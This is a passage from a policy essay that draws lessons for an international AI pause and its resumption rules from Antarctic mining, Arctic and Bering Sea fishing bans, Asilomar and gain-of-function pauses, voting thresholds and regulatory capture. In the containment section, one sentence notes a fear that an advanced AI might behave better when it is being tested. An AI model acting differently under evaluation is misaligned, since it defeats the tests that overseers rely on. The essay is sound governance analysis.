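Governments adopted the replacement, the Madrid Protocol, on 4 October 1991, and it entered into force on 14 January 1998. Article 7, as printed in the Centre for International Law's *1991 Protocol on Environmental Protection to the Antarctic Treaty* (1991), is one sentence: "Any activity relating to mineral resources, other than scientific research, shall be prohibited." Article 25 sets out how the parties could change the ban.

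1. At any time, the Consultative Parties can amend the Protocol if all of them agree.
2. From 14 January 2048, any one of them can also request a conference to review it.
3. The conference can adopt a change by a majority of the Protocol's parties. That majority must include three-quarters of the states that were Consultative Parties in 1991. There were 26, so at least 20 must agree.
4. The change takes effect once three-quarters of the current Consultative Parties have ratified it, including all 26 of the original ones.
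5. A change to the mining ban must include a binding legal regime with "an agreed means for determining whether, and under which conditions," mining would be acceptable.
6. If a change that the conference has adopted is not in force after three years, any party may give notice and leave the Protocol two years later.

The ban has no time limit, according to the Australian Antarctic Division's *The Madrid Protocol*, although many people believe it expires in 2048. It continues if nobody requests a conference or if the conference reaches no agreement. According to the British government's explanatory notes to the *Antarctic Act 2013* (2013), only unanimous agreement can modify the Protocol until 2048. After that, the parties will also have a second, only slightly easier route. *Introducing the Protocol*, by the campaign coalition ASOC, describes any change in 2048 as very unlikely.

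Under the second route, each of the original 26 can still block a change by refusing to ratify it, but the others can then leave the Protocol. Suppose that 25 of them want regulated mining and one refuses. Before 2048, the ban stands and the Protocol offers the 25 no way out. If a conference adopted a mining regime in 2048 and the last government still had not ratified it three years later, the others could give notice in 2051 and be free of the Protocol in 2053. The government that refused would then have to choose between mining under agreed rules and mining by states that had left. The exit clause addressed the United States' objection in 1991 to a ban that a single government could make permanent.

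A government can't use this clause just because it is impatient, since it can withdraw only after a large majority has voted for a change. The MIRI draft for an AI pause has no such condition on withdrawal. Drafters could copy the Antarctic one and allow withdrawal only when most members have voted to raise the compute cap and a minority has blocked the increase for several years. That might keep a middling power in the agreement, but the United States or China would probably not wait for a vote if it wanted to leave.

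Article 25 also shows how to write a resumption rule before knowing what the test for resuming should be. It requires governments to agree on a method of judging mines before they allow any, but doesn't itself describe an acceptable mine. An AI treaty could likewise forbid any increase in the cap until a binding agreement on how to judge safety was in force. The MIRI draft has no such requirement.

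This wording is weak because an "agreed means" need not be a good one. A committee that approved every application would qualify, and the main protection against that is that 26 governments would have to ratify the arrangement. If governments disagree about what the mining ban in Article 7 covers, such as whether a survey is scientific research or prospecting, Article 20 lets any party to the dispute send it to binding settlement after 12 months. But that right does not cover disputes about Article 25, so a tribunal might be unable to rule on whether a new regime was good enough to replace the ban.

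### A fishing ban for an ocean that nobody fishes

Until recently, ice covered the high seas around the North Pole all year and made fishing there impossible. As the ice shrank, the European Union and nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, agreed not to fish there until they knew more. They signed the Central Arctic Ocean Fisheries Agreement at Ilulissat, Greenland, on 3 October 2018, and it entered into force on 25 June 2021. Calderwood and Ulmer (2023), in *The Central Arctic Ocean fisheries moratorium*, call it a rare example of precaution in fisheries management.

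Article 3 of the *Agreement to prevent unregulated high seas fisheries in the central Arctic Ocean*, published by Fisheries and Oceans Canada, lets governments allow their ships to fish commercially only under conservation measures from a fisheries organisation, or under interim measures that the parties adopt themselves. No such organisation exists for most of the area. The parties thought it premature to create one because they believed commercial fishing was unlikely to become viable soon.

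Opening a fishery would take several decisions. A joint science programme studies whether the area has, or will have, stocks that people could fish sustainably. The parties meet at least every two years to consider the results and decide whether to negotiate a new fisheries organisation. Once those negotiations have begun and the parties have agreed on ways to keep the stocks sustainable, they may adopt interim measures. Each of these decisions needs consensus. Procedural questions need only a majority, but a question counts as substantive if any party considers it substantive.

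This arrangement may have a gap, because the North-East Atlantic Fisheries Commission already has authority over part of the area and Article 3 allows fishing under measures from existing organisations. In principle, the commission could open a fishery there without the consent of all ten parties.

The default outcome also changes with time. The agreement lasts for 16 years, until June 2037, and then continues in five-year periods unless a party objects. Until 2037, a government that wants to fish can only persuade the others or withdraw on six months' notice, which leaves the agreement in force for the rest. In 2037, one objection would end it for everybody. Governments would still have duties under the law of the sea to cooperate over fish stocks, but no specific ban would apply. A party that wants fishing rules will therefore have more bargaining power in the mid-2030s than it has now,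 and the parties that prefer the ban have a reason to settle the rules before then.

### Five years of meetings

The parties have already missed one deadline. They had until June 2024, three years after the agreement entered into force, to adopt rules for exploratory fishing, meaning limited catches to find out whether a fishery would be sustainable. At their 2024 meeting in South Korea, they could not agree on the conditions, according to the WWF Global Arctic Programme's *Fishing in the Central Arctic Ocean must wait*.

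A year later, the draft still contained many unresolved passages, according to CAOFA's *Fourth Meeting of the Conference of the Parties* (2025), the report of a meeting in Tromsø, Norway. Delegates had not settled how to review and approve each fishing plan, whether inspectors could board ships, or what a crew should do if it encountered a vulnerable ecosystem. They also disagreed about how to define such an ecosystem. China wanted to exclude sea-ice habitats, while Indigenous representatives stressed that marine mammals breed there. A working group continued the talks in Tokyo in February 2026, the Inuit Circumpolar Council (2026) reports. The parties were still developing the rules when they met in Brussels in June, according to ArcticToday's *This Arctic fishing treaty has kept Russia, China and the US working* (2026).

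When the Seabed Authority missed its deadline, it faced the possibility that a mine would operate without rules. Missing the Arctic deadline has no such consequence, because exploratory fishing remains forbidden until the measures exist. But the parties want exploratory fishing to help them judge a commercial fishery, so the dispute over how to run the trial is delaying the evidence for that larger decision. An AI pause could have the same difficulty if its members had to agree on detailed rules before researchers could train even one larger model for safety tests.

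The science programme is also short of resources. In Tromsø, the chair of the scientific group asked governments for more ships, staff and support, and the parties acknowledged that there was little or no mapping or monitoring of the ecosystem. Governments have little reason to pay for research into a fishery they do not expect to open. Safety research during an AI pause would have more supporters, but drafters who want it to inform a resumption rule would be wise to fund it in the treaty.

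ArcticToday reports that the parties to the Arctic fisheries agreement have met every year since 2022 and that Russian experts took part each time, unlike in the Arctic Council, the region's main forum. Participants in a workshop described in the Belfer Center's *Arctic Ocean Governance* (2026) counted these regular meetings among the agreement's strengths. An AI pause would need the United States and China to keep meeting through years of rivalry, and the Arctic agreement shows that they can, at least when neither gives up anything it currently wants.

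### A number in the text

The Donut Hole is a patch of high seas in the Bering Sea, between the American and Russian zones. Foreign fleets began catching large amounts of pollock there in the 1980s, and nobody regulated them. The catch rose from 181,200 tonnes in 1984 to more than 1.4 million in 1989, then fell to 293,400 in 1991 and 10,000 in 1992, according to NOAA Fisheries' *Report of the 28th Annual Conference of the Parties* (2024). China, Japan, Poland, Russia, South Korea and the United States agreed to stop fishing there in 1992.

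Two years later they signed the *Convention on the Conservation and Management of Pollock Resources* (1994), which contains a resumption rule. The parties set each year's total catch as follows.

1. A scientific committee assesses the stock, and the parties try to agree on a limit by consensus.
2. If they fail, one American and one Russian institution jointly estimate the size of the stock.
3. If those institutions lack the information to do so, the American one estimates the pollock in a smaller area around Bogoslof Island, in American waters. The parties then treat that figure as 60 per cent of the whole stock.
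4. If the stock is below 1.67 million tonnes, the catch is zero. At or above that level, a table in the annex gives the catch.

The latest survey, in 2020, estimated the Bogoslof stock at about 345,000 tonnes. Dividing by 0.6 gives 575,000 tonnes for the whole stock, about a third of the trigger. Elsewhere the same report gives 367,900 tonnes for Bogoslof, which would make the total about 613,000. The fishery could reopen by this method only if scientists found slightly more than a million tonnes around Bogoslof.

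Commercial fishing has never resumed. The parties set the limit for 2024 at zero, and the committee knew of no illegal fishing in the area. They did this with very little organisation. The 28th conference was held remotely, China could not take part, and after eight months the members still had not agreed on who would host the next one. A body in that condition could hardly have negotiated a new resumption rule, but it could apply the existing one by comparing an estimate with a set number.

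The 1.67-million-tonne threshold applies only when the six governments fail to reach consensus, so they could in principle agree to fish a smaller stock. It mainly affects how they bargain. When the stock is below the threshold, a government that wants to fish gains nothing by refusing to compromise, because the default catch is zero. Stalling doesn't help a government that wants to keep the closure once the stock is above the threshold, because the table then allows a catch. A resumption rule for an AI pause should work in much the same way.

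The drafters were less thorough about dividing the catch. If the parties cannot agree on national quotas, they must devise a system for managing the fishery, again by consensus. Hart and Moore would have advised nearly the opposite, since they thought it more important to settle the terms where one side's gain is another's loss. The stock has never recovered enough to show whether the parties would deadlock over their shares.

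### Who does the counting

A numerical rule gives power to whoever produces the number. The United States suspended the Bogoslof survey in 2023 for lack of funds and was considering a survey every four years instead of every two. Japan, which had joined in the hope of reopening the fishery, called the suspension regrettable and pointed to signs that the stock had grown since 2014. The United States replied that the stock had since peaked and was unlikely to change much within a few years.

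The United States loses little by waiting, because its own fleet fishes for pollock in American waters. The regional council there recommended a limit of 1.375 million tonnes for 2026, according to the Alaskan radio station KUCB (2025), which is almost as much as all the foreign fleets took from the Donut Hole in their best year. The last estimate of the stock was so far below the trigger that a new survey would probably not have changed the result, so this does not look like capture. But if the stock were close to the trigger of 1.67 million tonnes, a country with no interest in reopening the fishery could delay the reopening just by not sending a survey ship.

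The trigger could also be wrong. If the Bering Sea has changed so much that the stock can no longer reach 1.67 million tonnes, the ban is permanent, although nobody decided that it should be. All six governments must accept any change to the annex.

For an AI pause, the larger obstacle is that nobody has a comparable number for safety. Drafters could still copy the fallback for disputed estimates by naming an American and a Chinese institute to assess the evidence jointly, and specifying whose figure counts if the two cannot agree. Japan in effect accepted the American institute for that role in the fisheries case, but neither the American nor the Chinese government would accept the other's institute, so they would need a third.

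### How much the parties gave up

The three treaties differ in what they require and in how much power they leave to a single government.

| Treaty | What must exist before the activity can start | If governments cannot agree | What one government can do alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Madrid Protocol | A binding regime with an agreed way to judge mining | The ban continues | Refuse to ratify a change, if it was a Consultative Party in 1991 |
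| Central Arctic agreement | Measures to manage the fishery | The ban continues, at least until 2037 | Block new measures, or end the agreement in 2037 or at a later renewal |
| Bering Sea convention | A stock of 1.67 million tonnes, or a consensus to fish a smaller one | The text sets the total catch | Block the division of the catch |

All three bans have held, and in each case governments gave up little when they agreed. Nobody was mining in Antarctica or fishing in the central Arctic. Governments did not agree on a limit for the Bering Sea fishery while it was very valuable, between 1984 and 1989, when the catch grew eightfold. By 1992 the fishery had collapsed. Even the whaling moratorium, which whaling countries resented for decades, came after whalers had depleted the most valuable species.

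Many of the governments that banned Antarctic mining also belong to the commission that manages krill, small crustaceans that fleets already catch in the region. At their October 2026 meeting in Hobart, the commission's members failed to agree on new marine reserves or revised fishing rules, the tenth year in which the talks had failed (Heilprin 2026, *Antarctic protection talks fail for 10th year amid krill fishing dispute*). The value of the catch is probably part of the reason. But the default also differs, because krill fishing continues if members cannot agree, whereas mining stays banned. This comparison therefore cannot separate the effect of money from that of the default.

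Advanced AI is more like pollock in 1988 than like Antarctic coal, because companies already make money from it and expect to make much more. It would be terrible if agreement on AI came only after a disaster, as agreement on the Donut Hole came only after overfishing. Drafters could reduce the immediate sacrifice by setting the compute cap above the largest existing models, so that companies gave up only systems they had not yet built. The MIRI draft sets its cap below models already in wide use, which would require a considerably larger sacrifice. Even a higher cap would cost investors money, because they have already paid for data centres expecting larger models.

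Countries would also give up more by pausing as chips and training methods improved. The Arctic parties face a milder version of this problem, because fish may move north as the ice retreats, and any party can end the agreement from 2037. The Antarctic rules would suit an AI pause better, since the ban continues by default and members can leave only after most of them have voted for a change. For the same reason, it would be harder to persuade governments to accept them. A government that expected AI to become more valuable would know that it might later want to leave, and would ask for an easier exit before it signed.

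## Gene splicing and dangerous pathogens: research pauses ended by committees

Pauses in biological research have usually been much shorter than the bans on Antarctic mining and Arctic fishing, which could last for decades. In 1974 scientists agreed to put off certain experiments with DNA, and seven months later they agreed to resume most of them. The US government stopped funding some virus research in October 2014 and started again in December 2017. It began another pause in May 2025 and promised new rules within 120 days, but that pause was still in force in late 2026.

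### The letter of 1974

By the early 1970s, biologists could cut DNA from one organism and splice it into DNA from another. They usually copied the result, called recombinant DNA, inside *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, was planning an experiment with genes from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters. Robert Pollack, a microbiologist in New York State, telephoned Berg to object. *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991) reports that Pollack later called the situation a "pre-Hiroshima condition".

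Scientists at a 1973 conference asked the US National Academy of Sciences to study the risks. The academy formed a committee headed by Berg, and so "bounced the problem right back to the molecular biologists", as Time's *Doomsday* put it. The committee's letter, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1974), appeared in *Science* that July. It asked scientists everywhere to defer two types of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make new toxins. The other would join DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause cancer, to DNA that copies itself inside bacteria.

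The experiments were to wait until researchers had either better evaluated the hazards or developed adequate ways to stop the new molecules from spreading. The signatories also asked the director of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, to consider setting up a committee to study the hazards and write guidelines, and they called for an international meeting early in 1975. They admitted that their concern rested on "potential rather than demonstrated risk".

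### Resuming before the guidelines existed

NIH established its committee in October 1974. The international meeting took place from 24 to 27 February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre in California. About 150 people attended, including 52 scientists from 15 other countries, 16 journalists and four lawyers. The published summary, *Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (1975), reports that participants focused particularly on whether to end the pause. They decided that most of the work could go ahead with suitable precautions, but that a few experiments were still too dangerous.

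The NIH committee first met around the end of the conference. It recommended that researchers follow the Asilomar proposals while it wrote more detailed guidelines, which took another sixteen months. Most people who wrote in about its first full draft thought the rules too lax, while others thought them too strict. The members then compared three versions line by line and voted on each item. NIH issued the guidelines on 23 June 1976.

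The pause therefore ended under a provisional rule. Finke's timetable for AI has no such rule. Neither condition in the letter had clearly been met by then. Researchers had done little to measure the hazards, and the weakened bacteria meant to keep recombinant DNA from spreading were not ready. In December 1975, a workshop still expected the safest of these bacteria only "in the near future". But scientists no longer had to wait for anyone to solve the hardest cases before doing low-risk experiments.

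### Matching precautions to risk

The guidelines used physical and biological containment. Physical containment had four levels, from level-one laboratories for organisms that scientists considered harmless to level-four laboratories with airlocks, elaborate ventilation and protective clothing. Biological containment meant using bacteria too weak to survive for long outside the laboratory.

Experiments with riskier DNA needed stronger barriers, but researchers could sometimes make up for a less secure laboratory by using safer bacteria. For example, most experiments with primate DNA were allowed with weakened bacteria in a level-four laboratory, or in a level-three laboratory if the bacteria had passed further tests.

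According to the National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981*, NIH relaxed the rules in January 1979, especially for work with *E. coli*, after such experiments had produced no harmful side effects. NIH also gave researchers' own institutions more responsibility for enforcement. It could make these changes fairly easily because the guidelines were not law. Members of Congress introduced at least twelve bills to regulate the research between 1976 and 1979, but none passed.

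A few years without accidents in contained laboratories is weak evidence about what would happen with less containment. NIH dealt with this by loosening the rules in stages, so each stage could provide evidence about the next. Finke wants gradual increases in a compute cap to work in much the same way. Loosening the rules in stages also avoided the problem in the seabed and Arctic talks, where disputes over the rules are holding up research that would help settle those disputes.

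### Scientists as judges of their own field

The biochemist Erwin Chargaff objected that NIH had an irreconcilable conflict of interest, since it paid for most of the research it was going to regulate. The membership of NIH's committee also concerned critics, because all the original members were researchers. David Hogness of Stanford had signed the 1974 letter, which cited his unpublished work with recombinant DNA. He then joined the committee and chaired the group that wrote its first draft guidelines.

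The field was also attracting commercial interest. *Dealing With Experts*, by the radical scientists' group Science for the People, reported that Wall Street was inviting molecular biologists to give briefings. General Electric held three patents in the field, and Stanford and the University of California had applied for others.

The committee's expertise was also narrower than it looked. Fredrickson, who directed NIH during the controversy, wrote that many molecular biologists had received "only rudimentary instruction" in handling dangerous microbes or in how microbes live in the wild. They knew how to splice genes, but the public wanted to know whether the products could escape and spread. A panel of AI developers would have a similar weakness if it had to judge how a new system would affect employment or military stability.

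The scientists had hoped that regulating themselves would keep others from regulating them, but Fredrickson recalls about five years of public conflict after Asilomar. The city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, held hearings on experiments at the local universities and set up its own committee to inspect them. Friends of the Earth, an environmental group, sued to stop the research until NIH had published a full environmental impact statement. NIH had issued the guidelines before finishing the statement, which it completed in October 1977.

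In 1978 Joseph Califano, the cabinet secretary responsible for NIH, ordered it to add members of the public to the committee. Ray Thornton, a former congressman, became its chairman. According to the National Library of Medicine, Berg and other scientists protested because they feared that lay members would not understand the issues. Fredrickson had reservations too, but later decided that the change had reduced political tension. Research continued under the expanded committee, which oversaw further loosening of the rules.

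Defenders of the scientists can point out that the feared harms never appeared. The National Library of Medicine's history finds no new epidemic pathogen produced by accident in three decades of this research. That supports the scientists' judgement of the danger much more than the way they made the decision. If gene splicing in weakened *E. coli* was never very dangerous, even a badly biased committee would have had the same safety record. The better evidence in their favour is that they stopped their own work before anyone forced them to, and then accepted rules strict enough that NIH could later relax them.

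### What the pause missed

The 1974 letter deals only with accidents, not deliberate misuse, and its signatories had no way to check whether anyone was ignoring their request. Josh Thorsteinson points out in a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum that the pause did not stop DNA research in the Soviet Union's secret biological weapons programme. The Soviet government had signed a treaty banning such weapons in 1972 and broke it, so an appeal in a scientific journal was unlikely to affect its programme.

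The American biologist Clifford Grobstein asked during the controversy whether the United States should prohibit "what the Soviet Union or any other nation may encourage". He noted that gene splicing took little money or sophistication. An AI pause would be easier to verify in this respect, because inspectors could count chips. Private laboratories were a smaller problem, because few of them used the technique in 1976 and federal agencies made those few follow the NIH guidelines.

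### The funding pause of 2014

In 2011 two research groups announced that they had made forms of H5N1 bird flu that could pass between mammals. Influenza researchers paused this kind of work in January 2012, at first for 60 days, but the pause lasted a year while governments worked on new rules (Yandell, in *Regulating Dangerous Research*).

The US government imposed the next pause in October 2014, after several safety lapses at federal laboratories. It halted funding for new experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more transmissible in mammals, as The Scientist's *dual-use research* reported. Supporters of such work, known as *gain-of-function research*, hope to learn how a virus might evolve before it does so naturally. The government also asked researchers who already had funding to stop voluntarily. The pause initially affected 21 NIH projects, but the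 agency later exempted ten of them.

The government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel of outside experts, how to evaluate the research. NIH hired Gryphon Scientific, a consulting firm, to study the risks and benefits. The board used that study in its final report of May 2016 and concluded that only a small part of the research needed extra oversight. It was most concerned about experiments that could produce a virus both highly transmissible and highly virulent.

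In January 2017 the White House told agencies what a review process should include. An agency could lift the pause once it had adopted such a process, and the Department of Health and Human Services did so that December. Under its framework, a group of officials from several fields would review a risky project before NIH could fund it.

By early 2023 the group had reviewed only three projects. Perhaps few others were dangerous enough to need review. But Chargaff's objection applied again, because NIH decided which proposals to refer, and a funder that wanted to support a project had some reason to find that it did not need review. According to NIH, the government wrote a broader policy in 2024 to replace this framework and several older rules.

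### The pause of 2025

The 2024 policy never took effect. It was due to start on 6 May 2025, and universities had prepared for it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. On 5 May President Trump signed an executive order to revise or replace it. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Achieves Improved Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025) accused researchers of using "subjective interpretation" of earlier policies to evade oversight.

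Two days later NIH stopped accepting applications for dangerous gain-of-function research and said it would also suspend existing projects (NIH's *Implementation Update* (2025)). It intended to resume funding once the order's new oversight system was in place, according to the Washington Examiner's *NIH terminates risky ‘gain of function’ research ‘effective immediately’*. The order affected much more than influenza and coronavirus research. Treatment Action Group, which campaigns for research on tuberculosis and HIV, counted at least 22 suspended tuberculosis grants. It also cited a letter in which an NIH official listed another 172 awards, on various subjects, for possible suspension.

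The replacement policy was due on 2 September 2025. Reason (2025) reported later that month that the administration had missed the deadline. The administration published the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) on 20 July 2026, more than ten months late.

The policy bars federal agencies from funding an experiment that seeks one of seven outcomes, or has a "substantial risk" of producing one, if it could also have serious consequences for society. The outcomes include making a pathogen more transmissible and making it resistant to treatment. For this research, the ban replaces a temporary suspension and has no end date. If an experiment only has the potential to produce such an outcome, an agency may fund it after a new independent body has reviewed it.

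Researchers still assess their own work first, but the new body may audit up to a quarter of the cases where they report no danger. Its members must have no conflicts of interest. But NIH and the other funding agencies set up the body, and they make the final decision after receiving its advice.

The pause continues after the policy's publication until agencies have issued detailed guidance and created the review body. They had 90 days, until 18 October, to create the body. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) gave them 120 days, until 17 November, to issue the guidance, although another passage in the policy allows 180 days. In late November, Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a list of regulatory changes, still described the research as paused and included no NIH guidance on restarting it.

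Scientists disagree about the policy. The American Society for Microbiology said the policy would impede the country's response to infectious disease, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long wanted stricter controls, thinks agencies could apply it in ways that range "from too permissive to too restrictive" (quoted in the Society of Environmental Journalists' *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*). How strictly the policy is applied will depend largely on how agencies distinguish a substantial risk from a mere potential.

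### Why most of these pauses ended quickly

| Pause | Who decided on resumption | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|
| Gene splicing, 1974 | Scientists at a conference | 7 months |
| Bird flu, 2012 | The researchers themselves | 1 year |
| Influenza, SARS and MERS, 2014 | The US government | 3 years and 2 months |
| Gain-of-function research, 2025 | The US government | 19 months by December 2026, and continuing |

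The two shortest pauses ended when the people who had stopped work agreed to start again. They wanted to resume, and anyone who opposed the research on principle had no vote. At the whaling commission, members who opposed whaling on principle did have a vote, and they blocked resumption. The scientists in 1975 could move quickly largely because they made the decision themselves, which their critics disliked. AI companies might agree among themselves to restart just as quickly, but governments that feared the technology would have little reason to trust their decision.

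The biologists also depended on NIH, which funded the vast majority of recombinant DNA projects and could withhold money from anyone who ignored the guidelines, as the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* explains. Leading AI companies raise their own money. Governments could gain similar power over them by controlling chips, but the United States and China would have to act together.

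Thorsteinson adds that molecular biologists in 1975 were a small community, mostly in the United States, and expected to resume work within months. AI researchers are far more numerous and widely spread, and the rewards for continuing are much larger. Thorsteinson is right that these differences make a voluntary AI pause unlikely to work. They are a weaker objection to a treaty with inspections, although the larger rewards would also make a treaty harder to negotiate.

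Containment is the easiest part to copy. Governments could let researchers train somewhat larger models in isolated, monitored data centres, and relax the precautions as evidence came in. That evidence might be less reliable than it was for gene splicing, however. Many supporters of an AI pause fear that an advanced system, unlike bacteria, might behave better because someone is testing it.

The 2025 pause shows that a single government cannot always decide quickly. No other country could veto the new policy, yet the administration missed its own deadline by most of a year. The suspension stayed in force during the delay, which mainly hurt researchers who had no say in it. The administration could have let the less risky projects continue under the 2024 policy until its replacement was ready, much as biologists in 1975 worked under the Asilomar proposals. Governments that paused AI before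 writing any resumption rule would have no finished policy to use in the meantime.

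## What the cases show about deadlock and capture

The pauses in biological research ended quickly when the people who wanted to resume could decide alone. Most of the other bans last until several governments agree to relax them, and an AI pause probably would too.

| Case | Who writes the rule | Who adopts it | Vote needed | If nobody decides | Result by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
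| Finke's AI proposal | A new organisation | The parties | All of them, or a chosen subset | Unclear, probably lapse after five years | Proposal only |
| AI draft by Scher and colleagues | A technical body proposes each new cap | The United States and China | Either can block | The limits continue | Proposal only |
| Whaling | Scientists write the catch formula, members the inspection rules | Members of the commission | Three-quarters of votes cast | No commercial catch | Ban in force, but three countries hunt |
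| Seabed mining | The Authority's Council | The Council, then the Assembly | Consensus in the Council | No mining, unless a company uses the two-year clause | No rules and no approved mine |
| Ozone | The parties, with expert panels | The parties | Consensus, or two-thirds with a majority in each group | Existing limits and scheduled cuts continue | Limits tightened repeatedly |
| Antarctic mining | The parties | The parties | All, or a slightly easier route from 2048 | The ban continues | No mining |
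| Central Arctic fishing | The parties, with a science programme | The ten parties | Consensus | The ban continues until at least 2037 | No commercial fishing |
| Bering Sea pollock | The treaty already contains it | Six governments set each year's catch | Consensus | A formula sets the catch | No commercial fishing |
| Gene splicing, 1974 | Scientists, then a committee of the National Institutes of Health (NIH) | A conference, then NIH | Informal agreement | The voluntary pause continues | Resumed after seven months |
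| Risky virus research, 2014 and 2025 | The US government | The US government | None | Funding stays suspended | First pause ended after three years, second continues |

Five of the cases are international halts to whaling, mining or fishing, and governments have relaxed none of them. Three of these halts are weak evidence of deadlock, because hardly anyone has tried to mine in Antarctica or fish in the central Arctic, and the pollock covered by the third never recovered. Governments have pressed hard for permission only in whaling and seabed mining, and both cases ended in deadlock. The members of an AI pause would probably want permission even more than those governments did.

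### How a threshold and a default work together

A voting threshold sets how many members must support a change, and the default determines which side has to gather those votes. If the pause continues by default, the governments that want to resume must build a coalition, and if it lapses by default, the governments that want to keep it must do so.

Suppose an AI agreement has 33 members, as in Finke's scenario, and all of them vote.

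| Votes needed for a change | Members who can block it | Number favouring resumption at which neither side can win a vote |
|---|---|---|
| 33 (unanimity) | 1 | 1 to 32 |
| 25 (three-quarters) | 9 | 9 to 24 |
| 22 (two-thirds) | 12 | 12 to 21 |
| 17 (simple majority) | 17 | None |

When neither side has enough votes, the default takes effect. Under the three-quarters rule, if the pause continues by default and 20 members want to resume, it stays in force even though most members want to end it. If the pause instead lapses unless three-quarters vote to extend it, 13 members who want to resume can end it against the wishes of the majority. A high threshold therefore protects whichever default the drafters chose, whether or not that default is cautious.

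The side that prefers the default also has the advantage that its members need not agree on their reasons. Supporters of whaling needed one text that three-quarters of the commission could accept. Their opponents could reject a text because inspection was too weak or too expensive, or because they objected to whaling altogether. Opponents of resuming AI development might likewise include governments that feared rogue AI, unemployment or a rival's head start, and addressing one of these fears would not resolve the others.

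Delay would also do more harm in an AI pause than it did in whaling. In Gan's worked example, a pause stops being worthwhile after 18.9 months, or after 25.5 months if both countries do matching safety research and can verify it. The whaling commission spent 12 years on inspection rules, and the Seabed Authority has spent more than five years on mining rules since Nauru's request. Gan's figures are illustrative, but they would have to be far too low for a later body to have that much time.

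### Disputes that a technical rule cannot settle

A technical rule is a means to a goal that people have already chosen. The Bering Sea governments all accepted that fishing could resume once there were enough pollock, so a number could settle when to resume. The governments in the whaling commission had no such shared goal. The commission's scientists had thoroughly tested a formula for how many whales people can kill without depleting the stock, but that number is of little interest to a government that thinks nobody should kill whales.

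Members who share a goal must still decide how cautious to be. The whaling commission preferred a stricter setting of the formula than Norway and Japan did, and more surveys would not have shown which setting was right.

Finke points out that the parties to an AI agreement would need to agree on the reason for the limits as well as on the limits. Progress in safety research might satisfy a government afraid of human extinction, but one afraid of losing its military position would want to know who could resume fastest. Some people think nobody should ever build AI above a certain level, and a government that shared this view would have no reason to accept any test.

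Drafters could list the dangers that justify the pause and require members to explain their objections in terms of those dangers. That would expose some unrelated objections, but governments can disguise their motives, and members can stop giving weight to a listed purpose. For example, the whaling convention's stated purposes include developing the whaling industry, but most of its members now have other priorities.

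### Remedies for deadlock

Under a *qualified majority*, which is more than half of the members but not all of them, a single small member has no veto. Suppose each government has an independent 90 per cent chance of accepting a sensible resumption rule. Two governments would both accept it 81 per cent of the time, five would all accept it 59 per cent of the time, and all 33 would accept it only 3 per cent of the time. If 25 of the 33 were enough, the rule would pass more than 99 per cent of the time. Real governments influence and bargain with each other, so the true differences would be smaller, but every extra veto makes agreement harder. This is a reason for Scher and colleagues to be careful about admitting new members to their council, since each would get a veto.

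Finke's suggestion that a subset of the parties could approve the rule would have a similar benefit, but it would not resolve a dispute between the United States and China if the subset had to include both. If the subset could exclude one of them, that country might never join. In *Delegation under anarchy*, the opening chapter of a book on international organisations, Hawkins, Lake and colleagues expect governments to delegate less when their preferences differ more or when the voting rules do not match their real power. An AI pause would face both difficulties. A qualified majority is therefore most useful for limiting the power of the other 31 governments.

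Under the ozone treaty, a large majority can change the numbers for every country through *binding adjustments*, while new obligations need each country's consent. Scher and colleagues cite a similar distinction in the Chemical Weapons Convention, which makes technical changes easier to approve than amendments. Their own draft also separates the two, but either great power can block both kinds of change, so the separation saves time without removing a veto. Someone must also decide which procedure applies. In the central Arctic agreement, any party can require consensus on a question by declaring it substantive. An AI treaty would do better to list in advance which numbers count as technical.

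Governments have missed most of the deadlines in these cases, including two for seabed rules, one for exploratory fishing in the Arctic and one for American policy on risky viruses. The ozone negotiators met theirs in 1987, although there was no penalty for missing it. Growing evidence of damage to the ozone layer probably influenced them more than the deadline did. Finke also warns that a fixed end date could help lobbyists, because outside groups could coordinate around it to influence the decision on renewal.

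A *fallback formula* is the best protection against deadlock where people can write one, because it produces an answer without a vote. The Bering Sea convention has one, but nobody can write a complete equivalent for AI safety. Drafters could still use a formula for small steps. For example, the cap might double if two named institutes both reported that models at the current cap had passed a list of tests, while any larger increase would need a vote. At the estimated rate of progress in training methods, doubling the cap has about the same effect as seven and a half months of research, so the harm from poor tests would be limited.

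Many regulators try to separate the scientific finding from the political decision, so scientists estimate the risk and politicians decide whether to accept it. Giandomenico Majone, a political scientist who studied European regulation, objected to this arrangement in a discussion recorded by the European Commission. He argued that scientists make discretionary choices that largely determine the later decision, and that politicians lack the expertise to judge them. If something goes wrong, it is unclear who is responsible. Majone preferred to make the head of an agency, typically a former scientist, responsible for the whole process.

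The United States and China are very unlikely to give one official that much power over AI, so some separation is probably unavoidable. Drafters could reduce Majone's problem by having the scientists present their discretionary choices as options, as the whaling scientists did with their settings. Governments would then have to choose the level of caution themselves. But separation alone would not end a deadlock, as the whaling commission's unused formula shows.

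### How an industry gains control of its regulator

Resumption rules can also fail because one interest gains too much influence over them. In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), the economist Stigler argued that an industry generally acquires regulation and shapes it for its own benefit, because it has more reason to fight over the rules than the public does. For example, quotas on imported oil cost Americans about $5 billion a year, or roughly $25 each. Few people would study oil policy to save $25, but the companies that gained had good reason to hire lobbyists and support friendly politicians.

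Stigler's evidence includes the weight limits that American states put on lorries in the early 1930s, when railways were losing short-distance freight to them. Texas and Louisiana let a lorry carry 14,000 pounds if it served one railway station, but only 7,000 if it served two or more and therefore competed with trains. Across the country, limits were higher where the average rail journey was longer, farmers owned more lorries and more of the roads were good. These three factors explained about half the variation in the limits for four-wheeled lorries and a quarter for six-wheeled ones.

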